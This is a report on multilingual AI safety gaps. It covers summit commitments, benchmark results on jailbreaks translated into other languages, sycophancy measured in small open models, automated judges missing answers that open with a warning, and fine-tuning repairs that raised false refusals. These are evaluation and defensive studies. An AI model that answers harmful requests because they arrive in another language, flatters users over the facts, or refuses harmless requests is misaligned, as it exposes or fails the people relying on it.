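The obvious objection is that companies can ignore a voluntary promise. The Asia Group reports that the usage data are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no date for the multilingual tests. Companies that do nothing face no penalty, and public embarrassment is a weak substitute because few users know they have anything to complain about.

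Supporters of the voluntary approach can answer that the objection doesn't apply to every general duty. The duties behind the EU's Code are binding, so if the AI Office reads the Code as requiring tests in other languages, a provider that refuses takes a legal risk. This answer depends on the Office's willingness to adopt that reading, and it does little for ordinary users.

Voluntary promises can also have deadlines. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* records that in May 2024 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit, in France. They referred to the "evolving state of the science", as supporters of flexible standards do today, but still accepted a date. Uncertainty about methods is therefore a poor reason to leave the date out of the multilingual promise. By the Geneva summit, companies could publish what they have tested, even if they expect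 to test differently a year later.

A promise can also become law. The EU's Code of July 2025 requires providers that sign its safety chapter to have a safety framework much like the one companies had promised in Seoul 14 months earlier. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all from New Delhi and hopes they will lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, was less satisfied, telling Nolan that many of the risks discussed at the summit, from child safety to loss of control, were left out of the official outcome.

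The United States may follow the same path. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies agreed in September 2026 to a voluntary plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. At least four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had also signed in New Delhi. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering giving the plan legal force.

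Turning the New Delhi promise into law would be harder. Under the Seoul promise, each company agreed to produce a document by a certain date, so anyone could check whether the document existed. Under the New Delhi promise, each company chooses which subset of languages to test and how to test them, with no deadline and no stated duty to publish the results. Before legislators could make it binding, someone would have to make the choices that general duties were meant to keep out of the law, namely which languages count and what a company must show.

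## How large the gap is today and how well it can be measured

Recent tests disagree about which languages have the weakest safeguards, which makes it hard to decide which languages a safety rule should cover. In the largest test of commercial models from 2026, about a third of the versions were least safe in English. Small models that anyone can download are still much less safe in languages such as Khmer and Lao. None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026, and measurement errors are sometimes as large as the gap between languages.

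### Commercial models

The earliest tests found that models were safer in English than in other languages. According to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in 2023. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety, a test set in ten languages, and found that all four of the widely used models it tested gave more unsafe answers in other languages than in English.

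By 2026 the results were more mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 315 harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and most were cheaper versions such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team ran each model at up to four randomness settings, 61 configurations in all, and gave each configuration every prompt ten times in each language. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers, counting an answer as unsafe if it gave any usable help with the harm, even alongside a refusal.

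Across all ten languages, unsafe response rates ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude models, 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3% to 28.1% for xAI's Grok. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the earlier tests. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language.

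A model can seem safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of answers, too few to explain the difference. They also repeated the test with part of XSafety, and 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. In the original 2023 XSafety study, every model was safer in English. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the models, graders and exact prompts differ, but they suggest that English is no longer reliably the safest language. Alternatively, developers may have trained their models on these prompts, by accident or on purpose, since both test sets have been public for years.

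A reversed gap does not mean that a model is safe for Bengali speakers. Grok's rate in Bengali, its safest language, was 12.3%, still well above the overall rate of any GPT or Claude model. A regulator who looked only at the difference from English would miss this, and a provider could close a gap by making its model less safe in English.

Newer models were not always safer. Among the Gemini models, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest unsafe response rate and Gemini 3 Flash the highest. Claude 3 Haiku also had a lower rate than Claude Haiku 4.5. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the gap between languages grew or shrank.

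An unsafe response rate also doesn't explain why a model failed. The model may be unsafe in every language, the language may be hard for every model, or someone may have translated one prompt badly. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to tell a weak student from a hard question. They estimated the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L as:

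P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in language L.
- β is how hard it is to answer the prompt safely in English.
- γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the difficulty it adds to this prompt alone.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ turns the result into a probability. It gives 50% when the model's safety exactly matches the difficulty.

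In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If many models fail on one prompt in Thai but handle it well in English, τ is high, and the translation is an obvious possible cause. After allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. The hardest prompts tended to concern physical harms such as theft and weapons. A model can therefore do well on average in Javanese and still handle particular dangerous requests badly.

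Answers in low-resource languages also varied more when the team repeated a question, so asking each question only once gives less reliable results in those languages.

### Small open models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. It matters to ordinary users because they may want to check a belief that is mistaken. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, using 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, translated into 38 languages. This produced about 1.1 million test items across the six models. Two volunteers per language checked the translations.

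For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, then calculated which reply the model gave a higher probability, without having the model write its own answer. They averaged the log probability over all the tokens in each reply so that long replies would not score lower just because of their length. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply had the higher average.

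| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model did worst in the five languages with the least training data, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Gemma and Sarvam-M did about as well in the low-resource group as in the high-resource one. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and vocabularies that cover the low-resource group's languages, many of which are Indian. Sarvam-M did far worse in the five languages outside that coverage.

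The models' gap between languages was no smaller on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities, than on neutral ones. For Qwen, the difference between the high-resource languages and the last group was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

These figures probably overstate how readily models agree with people in Khmer. A model that could not understand Khmer would choose between the two replies roughly at random, so its sycophancy rate would be around 50%, and several rates in the last column are close to that. Incomprehension is a weaker explanation for the results on safety-critical topics, where several models favoured the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

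Shah and colleagues also found that sycophancy tended to be higher in languages whose words a model splits into more tokens. They call this causal evidence, but these languages usually have little training data too, and either the splitting or the shortage of data could be the cause.

They defend testing small models by arguing that people with poor internet connections may depend on models that run on their own devices. If so, some speakers of low-resource languages use the models with the largest gaps.

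### The joint test led by Singapore

By February 2025, safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK had run a joint test, mainly to develop a common method. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as indicative. The models are now old, but the test remains valuable because people graded answers in all ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

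The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property violations, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some were harmless, included to test whether models refused innocent requests. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. For some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, the institutes used only part of the set.

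Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to judge whether each answer was acceptable. Human graders then reviewed the same answers, and their verdict was final where they disagreed with the third model. The published results list the two models as A and B without identifying which is which.

On average, model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and model B 73.7%. In every language, both models scored within roughly 10 to 15 points of their English results. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the user's language.

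The averages hide differences between kinds of harm. Jailbreaking was the weakest area overall. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreak prompts. Japan's team reported that jailbreak prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so scarce data can't fully explain the gap.

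On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages. Its share of acceptable answers was about 8 points below the best other language for model A and about 14 points below for model B. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy prompts, and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. Because the average difference between French and English was only about one point, a provider that published only its French average would appear to have no gap.

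Some answers were safe but of little use to people who can't read English, even when a refusal came with helpful advice. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and 62% of the answers in one Japanese test were in English.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they did only one run per language and had few graders for most languages. With 100 prompts in a category, a five-point difference between two languages could easily be due to chance.

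### Filters and local AI rules

Most multilingual tests use general categories of harm, often from English-language datasets. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from local rules instead. They collected 17 laws, draft laws, guidelines and policy documents from 13 countries and regions, and had GPT-5 extract safety rules from each document in its original language. They then used language models to generate test items directly in that language, some that broke the rules and some that didn't.

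The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. It has about 51,000 items, of which 20,000 are for testing. An item stayed in only if at least four of five language models gave it the same label, safe or unsafe. When native speakers graded a sample, they agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time on average.

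BabelSafe tests filters rather than chatbots. The largest version of Qwen3Guard, whose makers advertise 119 languages, caught 44% of basic requests that broke a rule and 4% of more complex ones with local context. PolyGuard caught 67% and 21%, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 1% and 0%. The best of the existing filters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 94% and 72%, but the researchers gave it an advantage by including the relevant rule with each request.

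Many of the rules concern how organisations develop and use AI, and a filter trained to spot violence or hate speech would not be expected to detect breaches of them. Such low scores therefore don't mean that filters let almost all dangerous content through. The same Qwen filter had an average F1 score (from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms) of 0.69 on six older multilingual test sets and 0.08 on BabelSafe's more complex requests. These results suggest that general filters do not enforce local AI rules unless someone gives them those rules. Zhao and colleagues also built their own filter, which scored best on BabelSafe, but they had trained it on the benchmark's other 31,000 items.

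The main results pool all the languages, so they can't show whether filters work better in English than in Turkish. The method also depends on official AI rules, so it can't produce a test in Twi or Pashto until someone publishes suitable rules in those languages.

### Errors from translated prompts

Most tests in other languages begin as English tests, and translation can change a prompt's meaning. Zhang and colleagues took their 315 prompts from MultiJail, a public test set whose makers say native speakers translated it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali reviewed 945 of the translations for Zhang's team. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, about 11% in total. For example, a prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming up a car.

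If a mistranslated prompt asks how to warm up a car, a model that explains how has done nothing wrong, but a judge relying on the original English may still mark the answer as unsafe. Badly translated prompts tended to look harder to answer safely, but across the whole test, translation quality explained only about 1% of the differences specific to a prompt and a language. Mistranslation can badly distort the results for individual prompts, but it doesn't account for the gap between languages.

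Even an accurately translated prompt can be a poor test in another language. In Zhang's study, native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts that had given unusual results and found cultural mismatches in 12. Some mentioned American institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. In the joint test, one prompt depended on a T. S. Eliot poem being under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese grader assessed the answers, so the request was no longer a violation there. Farsi speakers often write to chatbots informally, but the translators had used formal Farsi.

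Participants in Singapore's separate red-teaming challenge on stereotypes in Asian languages could use local knowledge to find problems that a translated English test would not include. But the number of times they succeeded can't be converted into an unsafe response rate, because they chose their questions to make the models fail. The count shows that the weaknesses exist, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

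### Errors from automated judges

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 9% of prompts in some language, but the automated judge catches only 60% of unsafe answers in that language. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 are unsafe and the judge flags 54, so the reported unsafe response rate is 5.4%.

Now suppose the true rate of unsafe answers in English is 6% and the judge catches 90% of them. The judge again flags 54 answers in 1,000, so the reported rate is 5.4% in both languages, even though the real rates differ by 3 percentage points.

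Judges can also flag safe answers by mistake. With both kinds of error, the calculation is:

reported rate = (true rate × share of unsafe answers caught) + (share of answers that are safe × share of safe answers wrongly flagged)

If the judge in the example also wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, the report would show 7.2%. That is closer to the true 9%, but only because the safe answers it wrongly flagged partly offset the unsafe ones it missed.

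An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true rate of unsafe answers from the reported rate, but measuring those mistakes takes a lot of human grading. Suppose human graders find 50 unsafe answers, of which the judge caught 30. With so few answers, the judge's real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. If there are no false alarms, a reported rate of 5.4% would then mean a true rate between about 7.5% and 11.7%. If 9% of answers are unsafe, people must grade about 550 answers to find 50 unsafe ones, which is feasible in French but may not be in a language with very few qualified graders.

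The joint test shows that real judges can be worse than the one in the example. Japanese graders marked 81 of one model's 400 answers as unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them, about half. The judge alone would have put the unsafe response rate at about 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, graders found 30 unacceptable answers and the judge caught 11, just over a third, which would have made the rate 2.8% instead of 7.5%. The judge raised no false alarms for either model. The difference between the shares it caught may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to measure a judge's error on one model and apply the same correction to the next.

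Judges most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Human graders in several languages saw this pattern, and judges often treated the warning as enough.

Judges also miss polite refusals. Farsi answers often explained the problem before declining, and the judge tended to detect a refusal only if it came at the start. In Japanese, it detected only 67 of one model's 152 refusals. This error has the opposite effect, because a test that counts every answer without a detected refusal as unsafe would make Japanese look more dangerous than it is.

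People and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of labels for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French, 6.7% for Korean and 5% or less for each of the other four languages. The French graders agreed with the judge on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of cases and disagreed more often about what counted as a refusal, so the disagreement figures should not be read as rates of missed harm.

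High agreement can also hide missed harm. The judge in the worked example misses 36 unsafe answers in 1,000 and grades the rest correctly, so it agrees with people 96.4% of the time but misses 40% of the unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 agreed with one human grader on 93.2% of 300 answers and with the other on 96.6%. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa averaged 0.96 in English but about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. The judge in the worked example would also score 0.73. GPT-5.2 could therefore have missed 40% of unsafe answers in Bengali, but these results can't confirm that, because kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms and there were only 30 answers per language.

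The choice of judge model can affect the measured unsafe response rate as much as the language does. When Zhang's team replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for the same answers.

Human graders are a better check, but they also make mistakes. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Japan's graders could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, so they may have agreed with it more often than they otherwise would have.

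### Languages without results

Most languages have hardly any evaluation results. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 multilingual benchmarks for Microsoft Research. The benchmarks contain 242 datasets in 219 languages, which leaves out most of the world's languages. They include almost nothing for Oceania, Central Asia or the indigenous languages of the Americas.

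Even a language on the list may be barely tested. By the survey's count, 48 of the 219 languages appear in only one dataset. (That is 22%, although the survey gives the share as 36% or 37%.) Datasets typically test the 160 languages with the fewest resources on one to three kinds of task, compared with 14 for the ten best-resourced languages. Those few tasks are mostly translation and classification. Uppadhyay and colleagues call safety coverage for low-resource languages "effectively nonexistent".

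Datasets that cover more languages tend to be worse tests. Across the survey, 56% of the language versions are translations from English, and the datasets with the most languages rely on translation most. Datasets that local speakers wrote from scratch cover few languages. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between a weak test in 100 languages and a good test in five.

If a language has only one dataset, its test results also become unreliable when the questions leak into training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of such leaks in tests of ability. They found signs in 67.9% of the model-language combinations they checked for one older dataset, but in none for a newer one. Their detection methods work less well in low-resource languages, so finding no signs there may be weak evidence that the questions haven't leaked.

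*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, which reviewed work published from 2020 to 2024, found a growing gap between the attention researchers gave to English and to other languages. Even non-English languages with plenty of text received little attention.

Results for "low-resource languages" are also hard to combine because researchers disagree on which languages qualify. Zhang and colleagues count Swahili as low-resource, while Uppadhyay and colleagues name it among the high-resource languages that appear in the most datasets. Shah and colleagues count Hindi as low-resource, though it has hundreds of millions of speakers. A law that used the term without a list or a definition would be open to the same disagreement.

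Statistics can partly make up for missing test results. Zhang and colleagues left out one language at a time and used results from the other nine to predict which of its answers would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, their method ranked the safe one higher 87.5% of the time. A regulator could use such predictions to decide where to test next, but they can't reveal a weakness that exists only in the untested language, which is the kind an attacker would most like to find.

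Developers could supply some of the missing results in their system cards, the reports that many publish with a new model. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that only four reported safety tests in several languages: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A. The other developers tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests. Eight releases gave no multilingual results, even for ability.

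The evidence gives no sound basis for saying the gap has narrowed in the flagship models of late 2026. Zhang's team tested mostly cheap models from earlier generations, Shah's team tested small open ones, and the joint test used two models that are now well out of date. Zhang's team, the joint test and BabelSafe all left out Pashto, Kurdish, Twi and Hausa. Uppadhyay and colleagues want developers to disclose, on a standard card with each release, which datasets they used in each language and whether the model might have seen the questions in training.

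## Whether a gap can be repaired after release

The law can be stricter about language gaps if providers can close them quickly. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but will explain it in Hausa. If the provider can fix this in weeks, a regulator can set a deadline, and the tester can keep quiet until the fix is out. If the fix has to wait for a new model, a deadline achieves little, and anyone who reads about a published gap can exploit it in the meantime.

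A model learns its languages during pre-training, which is slow and very expensive. Safety training comes later, as part of fine-tuning, and uses far fewer examples. A provider can fine-tune a model again after release, but it can't realistically repeat pre-training to fix one language. A gap can therefore be repaired after release only if fine-tuning, or a change outside the model, is enough.

### The case for acting in pre-training

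Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that fine-tuning comes too late for low-resource languages. They reviewed 207 studies and found that only 18 had meaningfully evaluated such languages. Their main argument concerns reward models, which score answers during one common kind of safety training. That training has three steps:

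1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its training minimises −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The wider the difference in the right direction, the smaller the result.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

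Lucas and colleagues report that the reward model ranks 49% to 50% of pairs correctly in low-resource languages, which is no better than guessing. The third step therefore encourages harmful answers about as often as safe ones, and more training of the same kind can't help because the scores contain no useful information. Lucas and colleagues trace the failure to pre-training, in which the model saw too little Hausa or Igbo to tell a good answer from a bad one.

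If they are right, a provider has to wait until its next base model to fix the gap in Hausa. But they acknowledge that the accuracy figure comes mainly from one paper, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), and needs replication. Shen, Tan and colleagues trained a reward model on machine-translated comparisons and tested it in five low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. They used Llama 2 7B, a small model released in 2023.

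Shen and colleagues also measured how often versions of this model gave harmful answers to dangerous prompts, leaving out irrelevant answers:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then trained with the reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |

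The gap was small before safety training and grew because that training helped high-resource languages more. Translating the training examples into every language did not prevent this, which supports the argument that the problem starts earlier.

The last row weakens it, though, because training with the reward model made answers worse in high-resource languages too. The reward model ranked only 63% to 66% of pairs correctly in those languages, so it was poor everywhere and worst in the low-resource group. Lucas and colleagues say its accuracy there stays at chance regardless of model size, but an experiment on one 7-billion-parameter model can't show that.

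Shen and colleagues also ran a small test of the proposed remedy. They fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pre-training on many languages, in the same way as the ordinary version. Harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. More extensive pre-training might do better, but this result gives little reason to expect extra text alone to close the gap.

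### Where the 78–89% figure comes from

Besides extra text, Lucas and colleagues want developers to add purpose-built safety material during pre-training, starting with about 20 widely used languages. They say this approach, called safety context distillation, reduces harm by 78% to 89%.

The figure comes from *Aya Model*, in which Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) built an open model for 101 languages. They wrote an instruction telling the model to check whether a request was harmful and, if so, to decline. They translated it into each language and added it before harmful prompts to get refusals from an early version of Aya. Then they removed the instruction and fine-tuned Aya on the prompts and refusals, which taught it to refuse without being told. They used 1,360 prompts per language.

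People judged 89% to 90% of Aya's answers to dangerous prompts harmful before its safety training and 4% to 11% afterwards. Its average scores on other tasks fell by 0.2 to 3.2 points. The drop in harmful answers is the best number in the case for early action, but the safety training happened after pre-training, so the drop is evidence that late repair can work.

The human judges graded answers only in English, Arabic and Hindi, none of which Üstün and colleagues class as low-resource. Lucas and colleagues nevertheless list a 78% reduction for low-resource languages. The evidence for those languages comes from automated grading by GPT-4, which rated 10% or less of the answers in Zulu and Scottish Gaelic as still harmful. GPT-4 tended to underestimate harm slightly on answers that people had also graded.

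Aya only partly refutes Lucas and colleagues. Its base model had already learned from text in all 101 languages, which may be why a little fine-tuning was so effective. The results suggest that a model has to learn a language during pre-training, but that a developer can add refusals later.

Lucas and colleagues also tested filters that classify English text as harmful or safe. The best filter was right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% on average across 50 other English dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the average gap to 0.2 points or less, but six dialect communities still had a rate of missed harm 5.6 to 6.4 points higher. Lucas and colleagues emphasise these remaining differences, but a provider deciding whether to attempt a repair would probably care more that fine-tuning removed nearly all of the average gap. However, English dialects are a much easier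 case than Twi.

### A missing connection inside the model

A model may also fail because it never connects a harmful request in Twi to the refusals it learned in English. In tests that Oppong and colleagues published in August 2026, little of the English refusal signal carried over to four African languages, which points to this kind of failure.

Safety training ties refusal to the way harmful English prompts shift the model's internal state. If a harmful Twi prompt shifts the state in the same direction, the refusal should carry over. If it shifts the state in an unrelated direction, the model may process the request without triggering the refusal. Each state is a long list of numbers, so Oppong and colleagues could calculate how much of the English signal remained:

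retained share = (English shift · Twi shift) ÷ (English shift · English shift) × 100

The dot means multiplying the numbers in the same position in two lists and adding the results. For Twi in the Qwen 2.5 model, this gives 20.0 ÷ 233.8, or 8.6%. Identical shifts would give 100%, and unrelated ones about zero.

Native speakers also rewrote the translated prompts with local references and idioms. This changed the retained share by at most a little over three points, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the weak signal. The literal and local versions of the prompts produced very similar shifts. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent the harmful ideas but don't route them to the safety mechanism. But it could just mean that the models represent two versions of the same Twi question similarly, without representing either as dangerous.

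Fine-tuning on Twi refusals may repair a model that understands a harmful request in Twi but doesn't connect it with refusing. A model that doesn't understand the request may instead learn to react to a few words and miss the same request when it is worded differently. Oppong and colleagues examined models as released and did not try to repair any, so their results fit either explanation.

### Repair in twelve European languages

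Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether such a gap can be repaired. They built RefusEU, a dataset of dangerous questions in 12 European languages that pairs each question with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used 2,889 examples per language for training and 1,400 for testing.

They started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the ability to refuse. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer. DPO does not need a separate reward model, the component that failed in Shen's experiment. The table gives the unsafe response rate after training on different sets of languages. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish,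 Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
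| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and the 70B results support this. After English-only training, the 70B model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. Part of that improvement may come from having more data, because the twelve-language set had twelve times as many examples.

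The smaller model's results don't fit this conclusion. Its average unsafe response rate across all twelve languages was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training on all twelve, although the paper's text describes the twelve-language version as the best for both sizes. Even in Latvian, the rate was lower after English-only training (6.2%) than after training on Latvian alone (8.1%). But English-only training also made the smaller model much less likely to reply in the user's language when that language was German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. The safety test counts a refusal as safe in any language.

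Repair reduced general knowledge only slightly. After training in all twelve languages, the average score on Global MMLU, a multilingual exam, fell from 52.4 to 52.0 for the smaller model and from 73.0 to 72.7 for the larger one. These averages cover nine of the twelve languages, plus Chinese and Korean, which were not in the training data. The correctness of answers fell more in a separate check with 50 everyday writing tasks per language, mainly in the smaller languages.

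The experiment may make repair look easier than it is. Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and removing a refusal mechanism may leave much of what they learned intact. Restoring refusals in Polish could be easier than creating them in a language in which a model never learned to refuse. RefusEU also leaves out half of the EU's 24 official languages, including Irish, Maltese, Greek and Hungarian. Latvian, one of the hardest languages it covers, still has far more digital text than Twi.

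### Scaling up with templates

Making training data for many languages is awkward because a well-behaved model will often refuse to translate a dangerous question. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October, get round this by taking the danger out first. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model replaces the words that make a question harmful with a labelled blank, such as "illicit substance".
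2. It translates the now harmless template into the target language.
3. It fills the blank in that language with something harmful, something innocent or, where one fits, something specific to the local culture, such as an extremist group.
4. Other models check that the result is fluent and still has the intended meaning.

The innocent versions teach the model not to refuse every question that looks suspicious. Neuwinger and colleagues produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English questions, and set aside a fifth of the original questions for testing. They made a separate test in 60 languages from 200 other questions.

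They then fine-tuned four small open models that already had some safety training, and afterwards applied DPO. The table compares each model before and after both steps. The first two results columns come from the 60-language test, and the last comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
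| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Safety improved nearly as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. This is the best evidence that a provider need not repair each language separately. But the result is an average, so one language could remain badly protected without noticeably changing it.

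The side effects were much worse than in RefusEU. Llama lost over 15 points in mathematics, and no provider of a general chatbot would release a fix that did that. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in partly caused the loss, so a company with better data might avoid some of it. Olmo became safer partly by refusing many more harmless requests. A provider that had to meet a deadline and report only its unsafe response rate could do the same without disclosing it. Lucas and colleagues therefore want developers to report the false refusal rate alongside the unsafe response rate for each language.

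The method also needs one model that can already write the target language and another that can grade it. It therefore can't be used for languages that no model writes well, which most need the data. People checked only a small part of the output, making 600 judgements across 11 languages.

### Whether more data is enough

Olofsson would object to the whole approach. In April 2026, before the template paper appeared, she described a "dataset fallacy", the belief that a language community is included once its language is in the training data. She argues that outsiders who collect the data also decide, without the community, what counts as harm and whether the system works. She points to Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers, which holds that communities should own the data about their languages and decide how others use it. She also cites UbuntuGuard, a safety test with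 questions written by 155 experts in six African countries. Its results showed that safety carried over from English gave only partial protection.

The best reply is that including people properly takes time, and users are exposed in the meantime. Neuwinger and colleagues call recruiting native speakers for this work "costly and slow". Üstün and colleagues report that the human-written part of Aya's training data, which covered 65 languages, took a year and 2,997 participants from 110 countries. If a chatbot will help someone build a chemical weapon when asked in Hausa, leaving that weakness open for a year to consult Hausa speakers hardly makes them better off.

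Automatic methods can also find some local problems. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same templates with local and generic terms, the two versions made the models fail about equally often but exposed different weaknesses. A test with only translated terms would have missed some of those weaknesses.

But this reply works only where outsiders and the community agree on what is harmful. Lucas and colleagues distinguish global harms, such as instructions for weapons, from local ones, such as caste-based slurs. Everyone wants a model to refuse requests that involve global harms, so a provider can start on those without asking each community. For local harms, someone has to decide which words are abusive and which questions about religion or history are legitimate.

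The template method leaves those decisions to models. Every question starts in English, so a harm with no English counterpart may never enter the data. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened question still seemed harmful to them. Training on those examples could teach a model to answer questions that local people think it should refuse.

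Refusal training also would not have helped the political refugee whom a chatbot advised, in Farsi, to contact the Iranian embassy. The refugee's question was innocent and called for better advice. To write it, a developer needs someone who knows why the embassy is dangerous. Olofsson's objection is therefore stronger for ordinary users than for deliberate misuse.

### Temporary fixes outside the model

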